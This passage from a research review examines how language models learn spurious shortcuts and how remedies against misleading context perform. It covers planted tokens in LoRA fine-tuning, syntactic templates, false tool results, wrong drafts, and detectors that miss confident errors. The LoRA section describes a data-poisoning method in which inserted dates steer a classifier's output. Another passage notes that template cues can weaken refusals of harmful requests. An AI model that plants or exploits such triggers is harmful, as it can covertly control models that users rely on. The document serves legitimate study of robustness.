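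The largest drop came from training SFT models to respond "no answer". A model that then gives this response to most questions is repeating its training data, which is a different failure from following a cue in the question.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are often more robust in mathematics, while SFT does better on passages. This conclusion mostly compares overall scores rather than how much the planted pattern changed them. On passages, SFT had the higher scores in most conditions but also the two largest drops. SFT also went through the data three times with a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO and KTO went through it once, with rates of 0.000003 and 0.000005. SFT's low mathematics scores could therefore come from heavier training, whatever the data contained. A condition with no planted pattern would help to test this.

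### Sentence structure as a cue for the subject

A cue can be much less visible than a date. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. If questions about countries usually have this form, a model might learn to answer any question of that form with a country. In the paper's most extreme example, the model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning.

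The researchers trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 statements of fact, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. Each type of fact had its own template. They then tested the models with the template from training and with a template that belonged to another type of fact. They also varied the wording by using synonyms, opposites, random words with the same parts of speech, or a paraphrase with a different structure. The table shows accuracy with the original template and then with the other one:

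| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Opposites | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

When the training wording was kept, changing the template cut accuracy by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model was no less affected than the smallest. With the original template, replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, so the models relied little on the sentence's meaning. But random words usually made the models fail, so the answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is unusual.

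The design makes it less clear that the wrong answers were mistakes. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral templates. One states only that the first thing "evidently shares an established relationship" with the second, without specifying whether the answer should be a country, a genre or something else. In training, the template was a good guide to the kind of answer wanted. When the test paired the genre template with a place, the clues conflicted and no clear instruction settled which to follow. The drop is strong evidence that models learn such links, but weaker evidence that the links override a plain question.

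The researchers also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of training instructions. One task was to judge the sentiment of a message. When synonyms replaced words in the instructions, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on familiar combinations of template and message and 48% on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36% and GPT-4o-mini from 100% to 44%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models.

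A further problem affects OLMo-2 as well. The researchers couldn't see exactly which combinations were in a model's training data, so they counted a combination as familiar if the model got it right with the original wording. Combinations that a model gets wrong with one wording will tend to go wrong with a synonym too, so some gap would appear even in a model that was never trained on FlanV2. The experiment with planted templates doesn't have this problem, because the researchers chose which combinations to train the models on.

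Shaib and colleagues also found that reliance on sentence structure can make a model less consistent in refusing harmful requests.

### Planted tokens in LoRA fine-tuning

Many developers adapt a model to a task with Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights $W$, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter holds 8,192 numbers at rank 1 and 524,288 at rank 64.

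In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts of one class, then fine-tuned models to classify texts. When every training text of that class had a date, one date per text was enough to control a model. After the researchers added a date to all 25,000 test texts, the model put 24,686 of them in the class that had dates in training, compared with 14,003 for a model trained without the inserted dates. A model trained with dates in the other class instead put 24,488 texts in that class.

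Mateos Salles (2026) reports in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a thesis that extends the work, that the dates varied from text to text. The model had therefore learned to respond to dates in general, not to one particular string. But a cue that perfectly separates the classes in training would mislead almost any learner, so this result doesn't show a weakness specific to LoRA.

With weaker cues, the effect depended on the adapter's rank. The researchers measured the gap between accuracy on test texts with the tokens placed as in training and accuracy on clean texts. They call this gap "accuracy degradation", although it is really the advantage a model gets from the tokens. When half of the texts had one inserted token each, the gap for a 22-million-parameter model grew with rank. When the inserted tokens instead amounted to 10% of the length of each affected text, the gap usually shrank.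 The table gives the gap in percentage points for this heavier planting, on film reviews (IMDB) and on multiple-choice questions (CommonSenseQA):

| Model | Reviews, rank 1 | Reviews, rank 64 | Questions, rank 1 | Questions, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic, 22 million | 20.14 | 6.97 | 9.49 | 9.96 |
| Snowflake Arctic, 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 | 10.04 | 8.99 |
| OpenELM, 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 | 9.99 | 9.23 |
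| OpenELM, 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 | 4.60 | 8.76 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.10 | 9.88 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.45 | 2.98 |

Mateos Salles proposes that even a rank-1 adapter can learn a simple cue, while the real task needs more capacity. When the cue is planted lightly, the adapter uses extra capacity to exploit the cue more fully. When it is planted heavily, the adapter has already learned the cue and uses extra capacity to learn the task. He presents this explanation as plausible but unproven.

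The evidence for a general rule about rank is mixed. On the multiple-choice questions, the gap hardly shrank for most models, and it nearly doubled for the larger OpenELM. The thesis reports that, with light planting, the gap for the 335-million-parameter model grew with rank for country names (from 0.67 to 3.00 points) and HTML tags (0.74 to 2.84), but fell slightly for dates (4.21 to 3.62).

The gap also depends on training time. At rank 1, it was 20.14 points after 500 training steps but 5.27 after 30,000, close to the 4.34 at rank 64. The small adapter may have learned the cue before it had time to learn the task. Mateos Salles and colleagues are right that longer training didn't remove the gap, but it removed most of the difference between ranks.

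Llama may have relied on the tokens in film reviews even though its gaps there were small. If a model classifies 95% of clean reviews correctly, the tokens can raise its accuracy by at most 5 points. Adding the tokens to reviews of the opposite class, as in the reversed history example, would show how strongly the model relied on them. Larger models didn't always have small gaps, since Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a gap of 12.3 points.

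### Cues in training and cues in the prompt

The thesis also reports that planted cues did not spread through in-context learning, where a model learns a task from demonstrations without changing its weights. This seems to conflict with the results of Tang and colleagues, whose models did pick up meaningless cues from demonstrations. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews many other studies of shortcuts that arise this way.

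Mateos Salles tested one model, Phi-3.5-vision, which handles images as well as text, on classifying small pictures into ten categories. He added a coloured patch to the example pictures and a matching token to their captions. If the model had learned the link between patch and token, a patch on the test picture should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy was usually lower with the patch than without it.

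The patch by itself lowered accuracy by up to 6 points, even when the examples had no patches, and that drop could hide a small benefit from the learned link. Tang and colleagues' test was more sensitive, because their cue pointed to the wrong answer. The equivalent here would be to put the patch that went with ships on a picture of a dog and count how often the model answers "ship". So the thesis gives some evidence that one vision model didn't learn this kind of cue from its examples, but little reason to doubt the earlier results with text.

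### Confident errors that detectors miss

A model that has learned a shortcut can be confident in its wrong answers. In the history example, the model that relies only on the year gives each verdict a probability of 90%, even when the link is reversed and 90% of its verdicts are wrong. Many methods of detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) look for signs of uncertainty, so they can miss these errors.

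Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, linked surnames to other attributes in data on 20,000 made-up people. Each person had a name and six attributes, including a birth city, university and employer. The strength of the link was $\rho$, the probability that the surname determined an attribute. Otherwise, the researchers picked the attribute at random. They trained small models on texts about 10,000 of the people and kept others for testing.

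To see why a strong link causes trouble, suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. A well-calibrated model that has never met a person would give the city linked to the surname a probability of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{100}.$$

With $\rho = 0$, this is 1%, so the model's uncertainty separates strangers from people it has memorised. With $\rho = 0.9$, it is about 90%, and the model would be confidently wrong about the roughly one stranger in ten who was born elsewhere. If asked about such a person ten times, it would give the same wrong city about nine times, so checking whether repeated answers agree would not help much.

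The researchers tried detectors based on the model's token probabilities, attention, and internal activations. Some worked well with no link, but most performed poorly at $\rho = 0.9$. The same happened when they continued training SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. They also trained models to respond "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. As the link grew stronger, the models refused fewer of the questions they should have refused, and recalled fewer facts about people they had seen in training. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

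Wang and colleagues add a mathematical argument about a much simpler kind of model. In one region of the input space, 99% of examples have the same label (+1 or −1), and elsewhere the labels are random. The average label is therefore ±0.98 in that region and 0 outside it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that fits all its training data and still generalises will make predictions close to 0.98 in size for new inputs in that region. A detector that flags predictions smaller in size than some threshold will miss the 1% of exceptions there. The argument explains how a model can generalise and still be confidently wrong, but applying it to language models requires a large simplification.

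The value of $\rho$ is unknown for real models, so the researchers instead measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were more confident and consistent when this measure was high. For gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most detectors did little better than chance in the group where the measure was highest.

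The Wikipedia evidence is only correlational. Things often appear together in Wikipedia because they really are connected, so the overlap also measures how much relevant information was available in training. A model might be confident when overlap is high because it has read a lot about the topic, and the questions it still gets wrong might be unusually tricky. The surname experiment is better evidence that a spurious link causes the problem, although it used small models and artificial biographies.

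### Planted and natural shortcuts

Planting a cue in training data lets researchers test its effect on a model, because they decide which examples contain it. If two models receive otherwise identical training, a consistent difference between them must come from the cue. Studying an existing dataset doesn't allow this, because a word that appears more often in positive reviews might also be real evidence that a review is positive.

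Because researchers plant the cues themselves, such as a date in every text of one class, these experiments can't show how common natural shortcuts are. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that most individual tokens in ordinary datasets predict the class poorly. Natural cues may instead be combinations of words, a tone or a format. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how selecting data can create them. For example, someone who collects lessons to teach a model a subject may unintentionally choose examples that all have a teacher's manner. Training can't separate the subject from the manner, so the model may answer unrelated prompts in that manner too. Causality-aware training, one of the remedies in the next section, tries to break such links.

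Shortcuts also occur naturally in recent models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for unintended behaviour in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 and the open model Tülu 3. One kind of failure was rejecting a true fact because of the question's format. They also built a tool that traces such failures to specific parts of the training data, which requires access to those data. Because they were looking for failures, the number they found doesn't indicate how often users would encounter one.

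To estimate how common natural shortcuts are, researchers would have to start from ordinary datasets and check many possible cues. *UNMASK* (2026) does some of this for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each with a short test that a computer can run on any text. The method then edits texts to check whether a pattern changes the classifier's answer. It can only check patterns that the language model proposes, so counting the shortcuts it confirms would give only a minimum.

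## Trials of remedies

A model that ignored all added text could not be misled by it, but it would also lose any useful information in it. A draft may be right, a comment may explain the code, and most tool results are correct. Researchers testing a remedy therefore need to know how it affects the model's answers when the context is accurate as well as when it is misleading.

### The three-condition test

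The minimum test of a remedy uses the same questions in three conditions: with no added context, with misleading context and with helpful context. Researchers run all three with and without the remedy. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems alone. These made-up scores show four ways it might respond to drafts:

| Response to drafts | No draft | Wrong draft | Correct draft |
|---|---|---|---|
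| Partly follows every draft | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Copies every draft | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Ignores every draft | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Uses only the good drafts | 60 | 60 | 90 |

Without the last column, a model that ignores every draft looks just as good as one that picks out the good ones.

The three scores also show when a remedy is worth using. Let $G$ be the points it gains on misleading context, $C$ the points it costs on sound context, and $m$ the share of context that is misleading. The remedy raises overall accuracy if $mG > (1-m)C$, which means

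$$m > \frac{C}{G+C}.$$

Going from the first row of the table to the third gains 30 points on wrong drafts and loses 30 on correct ones, so it helps overall only if more than half of the drafts are wrong.

### Telling a model to ignore comments

Lam and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the CodeCrash prompt, telling the model to ignore comments and anything else that isn't code. They tested it on the LiveCodeBench programs. The last two columns show accuracy without and then with the instruction:

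| Model and method | Clean programs | False comments | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 67.8% | 39.7% → 41.8% | 47.7% → 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 92.1% | 70.2% → 82.1% | 90.0% → 94.6% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 64.5% | 45.7% → 45.9% | 47.3% → 46.8% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 94.4% | 87.5% → 89.4% | 94.8% → 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, direct | 54.9% | 48.0% → 48.0% | 32.6% → 32.5% |
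| Qwen2.5-72B, step by step | 90.4% | 85.4% → 86.0% | 82.7% → 84.3% |

The instruction made almost no difference when the models answered directly. When they worked step by step, the instruction recovered about half of DeepSeek-V3's loss from false comments, but only about a quarter of GPT-4o's and an eighth of Qwen's. This may be because a model can leave a comment out of its written steps, whereas in a direct answer the comment is still part of the text that determines the next token.

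These results don't show the cost, because they include no clean programs with the instruction and no programs with true comments.

Deleting all comments before the model reads the code is a more reliable way to deal with false comments. Lam and colleagues made their clean programs this way, so it restores the clean score by definition. But it also deletes true comments and leaves false print messages in place.

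### Prompts and labels for tool results

Yang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt for agents with unreliable tools. One told the model to compare each result with its own knowledge and the demands of the task. Another told it to verify conflicting results by using tools again. The last told it to report conflicts and explain the basis for its answer. The table shows averages for six models. Each cell gives accuracy with correct tool results, then adoption of false ones:

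| Tool | Original prompt | Compare | Verify | Report conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Yang and colleagues favour the verification prompt because models given it adopted false results less often with all three tools, and were no less accurate when the results were correct. Its main drawback is extra tool calls, and the models still adopted 70% of the false search results.

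The comparison prompt lowered adoption more for search, by 7.8 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. By the formula above, the prompt would help overall only if more than about 30% of search results were false. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the model finds the right answer every time it rejects a false one.

Adoption is a poor measure of how well the prompt to report conflicts works. A model that gave the false value with a clear warning would still count as adopting it, but its answer would be much more useful to the user than the value alone.

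The researchers also attached labels to false search results and told the models to take the labels into account. Average adoption was 75.4% without labels, 70.3% with the label "Low" for reliability and 74.9% with "High". With numerical scores, it was 71.5% for a score of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95. Naming a source also lowered adoption slightly, to 72.2% for Reuters and 71.1% for the social network X.

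Some of these drops may come from the instruction to consider labels rather than from the labels themselves. For gpt-oss-20b, adoption fell from 81.4% to 67.2% with a "Low" label, but also to 74.6% with a "High" label. The difference between "Low" and "High" is a better estimate of the label's own effect. It averaged 4.6 points and ranged from 0.9 to 7.4.

The models still adopted 70% of results labelled unreliable, but the altered search results contained no correct answer for them to choose instead. The label test used only false results, so it doesn't show whether a mistaken "Low" label would lead models to reject correct ones. A search provider would also need a way to tell which results deserve the label.

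### Revising and filtering drafts

Labelling a draft as wrong recovered only part of the lost accuracy on most tasks, so Cheng and colleagues also tried changing the draft before the model used it. In one method, the model first revises the draft. In the other, the model writes a general strategy for the problem without using the draft, then uses that strategy to select only the steps in the draft that seem correct and useful.

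On GPQA, gpt-oss-20b scored 47.0% without a draft, 26.7% with an unfiltered wrong draft and 43.7% after filtering, so filtering recovered 17.0 of the 20.3 points lost. With a wrong draft and an instruction to check it, the model scored 16.9%. The filtering runs left out that instruction, so comparing them with the 16.9% score would overstate the recovery as 26.8 of 30.1 points.

The table uses this fairer baseline, with no instruction to check:

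| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, CRUXEval | 61.3% | 45.1% | 61.2% | 49.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, CRUXEval | 89.2% | 87.1% | 82.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, CRUXEval | 67.5% | 38.3% | 49.0% | 51.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
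| Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 92.0% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that filtering is the more robust method, but their evidence comes mainly from GPQA, where filtering beat revision for all six models. On CRUXEval, each method was better for three models, and on HMMT 2025, revision was better for four. Revision can also do harm, as it did for gpt-oss-120b on CRUXEval. A model has to read a wrong draft to revise it, so the draft can influence the revision.

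Both methods at least double the computation, and more drafts or cleaning steps increase it further. Some results exceed the no-draft score, such as Nemotron-32B's 92.0%, but the gain may come from the extra work rather than from anything useful in the draft, because writing a strategy gives the model another attempt at the problem. In a fairer comparison, the model would write a strategy and solve the problem without seeing a draft.

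If every draft were wrong, discarding them all would be the best remedy, since it would restore the no-draft score with no extra work. Filtering is worthwhile only if it preserves enough of the benefit of correct drafts. The comparison above did not test this because it used only wrong drafts.

### Training a model to start again

Cheng and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b to abandon a draft once it found an error. They used 80,000 pairs of a problem and a draft, half with correct drafts and half with incorrect ones. For each incorrect draft, they joined a trace in which the model correctly rejected the draft to a fresh solution the model had written without seeing it. For each correct draft, they joined a trace in which the model accepted the draft to a fixed passage that reused the draft's answer. They then fine-tuned the model to reproduce these combined traces.

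| Problems | No draft | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% | 27.8% |

The training recovered about two thirds of the loss on AIME 2024 but less than a quarter on each of the other contests. The AIME 2024 result covers only ten problems, so it is weak evidence that the training would recover as much elsewhere.

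When the trained model explicitly judged an AIME 2024 draft incorrect, it scored 52.9%, about the same as without a draft. Part of the remaining loss may therefore come from wrong drafts that the model failed to reject. The training may make those cases worse, because it teaches the model to reuse the answer from any draft it accepts. But the model also tends to give correct verdicts in attempts where it is reasoning well. On AIME 2025, the score in attempts with correct verdicts fell from 43.3% to 38.7% after training.

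The cost was a notable drop in accuracy when the draft was correct, even though half of the training examples showed the model reusing correct drafts. A rough calculation shows how much of a drop would be acceptable. If the model revises its own first answers on the AIME 2024 problems, about 48% of the drafts will be wrong. The gain of 23.1 points on those would outweigh a loss of up to

$$\frac{0.481 \times 23.1}{0.519} \approx 21$$

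points on correct drafts. On AIME 2025, where the gain was 1.9 points, a loss of more than 1.8 points would make the training harmful overall. These figures assume that the model responds to its own drafts as it did to other models' drafts.

### Rewarding the use of relevant text

Fine-tuning on examples did much worse in tests by Lee and colleagues. They built a training set, NoisyInstruct, from questions in four forms: alone, with a helpful hint, with a distractor, and with both. They compared fine-tuning on these examples to a special prompt and to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

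One version of the reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers. The other added a Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). The model had to copy or paraphrase the useful information from the prompt into a marked part of its reasoning, and a second model checked it against a reference. The table gives the harmonic mean of the eleven NoisyBench scores with hard negatives, the distractors that most resemble the question:

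| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Answer reward | Answer reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning made both Qwen models worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had. They also tried three systems that rewrite prompts or maintain notes for the model, with little success. These systems removed only some of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task required.

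For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers, and RARE added about 2 points. RARE's largest reported gain appears to come from a calculation error. With random documents, the paper reports that Qwen3-4B's average rose from 35.7 to 55.5 after training with RARE, a 55% improvement. But the eleven scores in the same row as the 55.5 have a harmonic mean of 44.7, which makes the improvement 25%.

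The DeepSeek model's clean average before training was 32.4, so 25.6 looks like a recovery of about three quarters of the loss. The ordinary average gives a similar result, rising from 26.8 to 42.4, compared with 48.5 on clean prompts. However, reinforcement learning can also make a model better at the questions, which would raise its clean score too. With distractors present, the trained model scored 42.3 on AIME 2025, slightly above the 41.0 it had scored on the clean problems before training. The distractors' remaining effect is the gap between the trained model's clean and noisy scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that RARE helps on clean prompts too, but their main comparison of remedies includes only noisy ones.

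### Training against false tool results

Training did little to make agents more sceptical of false search results. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on successful searches, including examples in which a model resisted a false result. They also tried DPO, with resistance to the false result as the better response, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Each cell gives accuracy with correct results, then adoption of false ones:

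| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8% / 83.1% | 90.7% / 78.6% | 91.1% / 78.4% | 92.1% / 80.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.5% / 68.8% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 94.7% / 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5% / 67.2% | 91.9% / 71.6% | 95.2% / 66.1% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

DPO was the only method that lowered adoption of false results for every model, but it also slightly lowered accuracy when the results were correct. Qwen3-30B gained 4.7 points with false results and lost 1.7 with correct ones, so by the earlier formula DPO would help it only if more than about 27% of results were false. Fine-tuning made gpt-oss-20b worse on both measures. Reinforcement learning mostly preserved accuracy but made two of the three models adopt false results more often.

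*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that training agents to resist malicious text taught them new shortcuts and damaged their performance on ordinary tasks. A harmless feature that appears mainly in the malicious training examples could become a cue, like the year in the history example, and the model may then react to it in legitimate requests too.

### Replacing familiar events with letters

Associations from training can also mislead a model, even when the prompt contains nothing false. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) tried to prevent this by hiding what a question is about. Suppose a puzzle states that all dogs are reptiles and all reptiles can fly, then asks whether dogs can fly. The answer is yes under the puzzle's rules, but what the model has learned about dogs suggests no. Replacing dogs, reptiles and flying with A,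 B and C removes those associations and keeps the logic.

In their method, GPT-4o-mini finds the events or categories in each question and replaces them with placeholders, which then become random capital letters. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the altered questions and altered the test questions in the same way. The tests were PrOntoQA, which consists of logic puzzles, and CLadder, which asks about cause and effect. Each had an ordinary version, a version that goes against common sense and a version with nonsense names. The table shows accuracy when the model wrote out its reasoning, after training without and then with the letters:

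| Test and training data | Ordinary | Against common sense | Nonsense names |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples | 99.5% → 87.5% | 70.8% → 82.5% | 79.0% → 81.0% |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data | 100.0% → 99.5% | 74.0% → 93.0% | 83.8% → 96.8% |
| CLadder, 100 examples | 68.0% → 76.0% | 68.9% → 78.0% | 62.7% → 69.4% |
| CLadder, 90% of the data | 95.4% → 93.1% | 95.7% → 94.6% | 88.1% → 88.6% |

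The letters helped most on PrOntoQA questions that go against common sense. Gui and Ji put the drop in performance on ordinary questions at no more than 3%, but it was 12 points with 100 PrOntoQA training examples. The drop nearly disappeared with more training data. On CLadder, the letters helped with 100 training examples but helped little or not at all with the larger training set.

Their mathematical argument doesn't explain the gains. They write the probability of an answer $Y$ to a prompt $X$ as a sum over possible events $e$ and logical structures $s$:

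$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{e,s}P(Y\mid s)\,P(s\mid X)\,P(e\mid X,s).$$

The paper attributes the bias to the last factor. But for any given structure, the probabilities of all possible events add up to 1, so this factor drops out, leaving the same formula that the paper derives for the unbiased model. A more likely source of bias is the model's estimate of the structure, $P(s\mid X)$, which familiar events could distort. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

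Simpler methods also helped. On the PrOntoQA questions that go against common sense, GPT-4o scored 67.0% when it answered directly and 80.3% when it reasoned step by step. Adding solved examples lowered the second score to 73.5%, although they had improved predictions in the grades task.

Hiding the subject of a question works only when the subject doesn't matter to the answer. In the grades task, replacing "study hours" with "A" would keep the model from using its reasonable prior beliefs about studying.

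### Deciding when to trust a result

Xu and colleagues tried to correct the opposite failure, in which models ignore correct output from their own code. Their method, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, needs no training. It pauses the model after each piece of code and calculates a confidence score from the probabilities of the $n$ tokens in the code. If $p_i$ is the highest probability the model gave to any token at position $i$, the score is the geometric mean

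$$\mathcal{C}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

If the score is at least 0.96, the method inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the output. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to reconsider its code or reasoning.

Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points for eight open-weight models. ReTool-32B, for example, went from 61.7% to 69.2%. The gains were uneven, and about two thirds of SimpleTIR-7B's improvement came from the Minerva set, where its score rose from 30.1% to 46.7%. The method also reduced the average number of tokens by 5% to 11% in the four models measured. Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.98 worked, but much lower ones reduced accuracy because they made the model rely on nearly every result.

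A high average can hide one doubtful token, which could be the wrong operator. If a 50-token program has 49 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.80, its score is about 0.986, well above the threshold.

More importantly, the score depends on the code, not on what the tool returns. If a model confidently writes `24 * 10` and a faulty executor returns 264, the method will have the model accept 264. It could therefore make models more vulnerable to the corrupted executor that Yang and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues did not test the method on false results.

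Yang and colleagues looked for a signal that does depend on the result. They recorded the internal activations of three models after the first output from the code executor, and trained a simple classifier to tell correct outputs from false ones. It scored 0.993 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the corruption reversed the sign of half the numbers and often turned whole numbers into long decimals. The classifier might have detected such surface features, so its scores don't show that the models had recognised the errors.

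They then tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. They subtracted the average activation for correct outputs from the average for false ones to get a direction $v$, and added a multiple of it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. On 100 new problems, a strength of 0.25 made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer false results and give more correct answers, without lowering its accuracy when the executor worked properly. Gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B also adopted fewer false results, but their accuracy did not rise by as much, because a model that rejected a false number did not reliably find the right one. At the highest strength, all three models became less accurate even when the executor's outputs were correct.

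### Remedies by type of misleading context

The table includes the labelled drafts and solved examples from earlier sections. A dash means that no study discussed here reported a trial of that combination.

| Misleading context | Instructions, labels or examples | Cleaning the context | Training | Trust signals or steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant distractors | Little gain for most models | Little gain | Rewards helped, but fine-tuning on examples mostly did harm | — |
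| False comments and hints in code | Almost no gain for direct answers, up to 12 points step by step | — | — | — |
| Wrong drafts | Labels helped on most tasks, but checking had mixed effects | Partial to full recovery, at double the computation or more | Gains of 2 to 23 points, but worse use of correct drafts | — |
| False tool results | Verification lowered adoption by 4 to 10 points, and "Low" labels by 5 | — | Small or inconsistent gains | Steering lowered adoption, with a clear gain in accuracy for one model of three |
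| Correct tool results that the model ignores | — | — | — | Confidence signal raised accuracy by 4 to 7.5 points |
| Uninformative features in the grades task | Solved examples reduced errors | — | — | — |
| Misleading associations from training | Step-by-step reasoning helped, but solved examples reduced the gain | — | Random letters helped most on questions that go against common sense | — |
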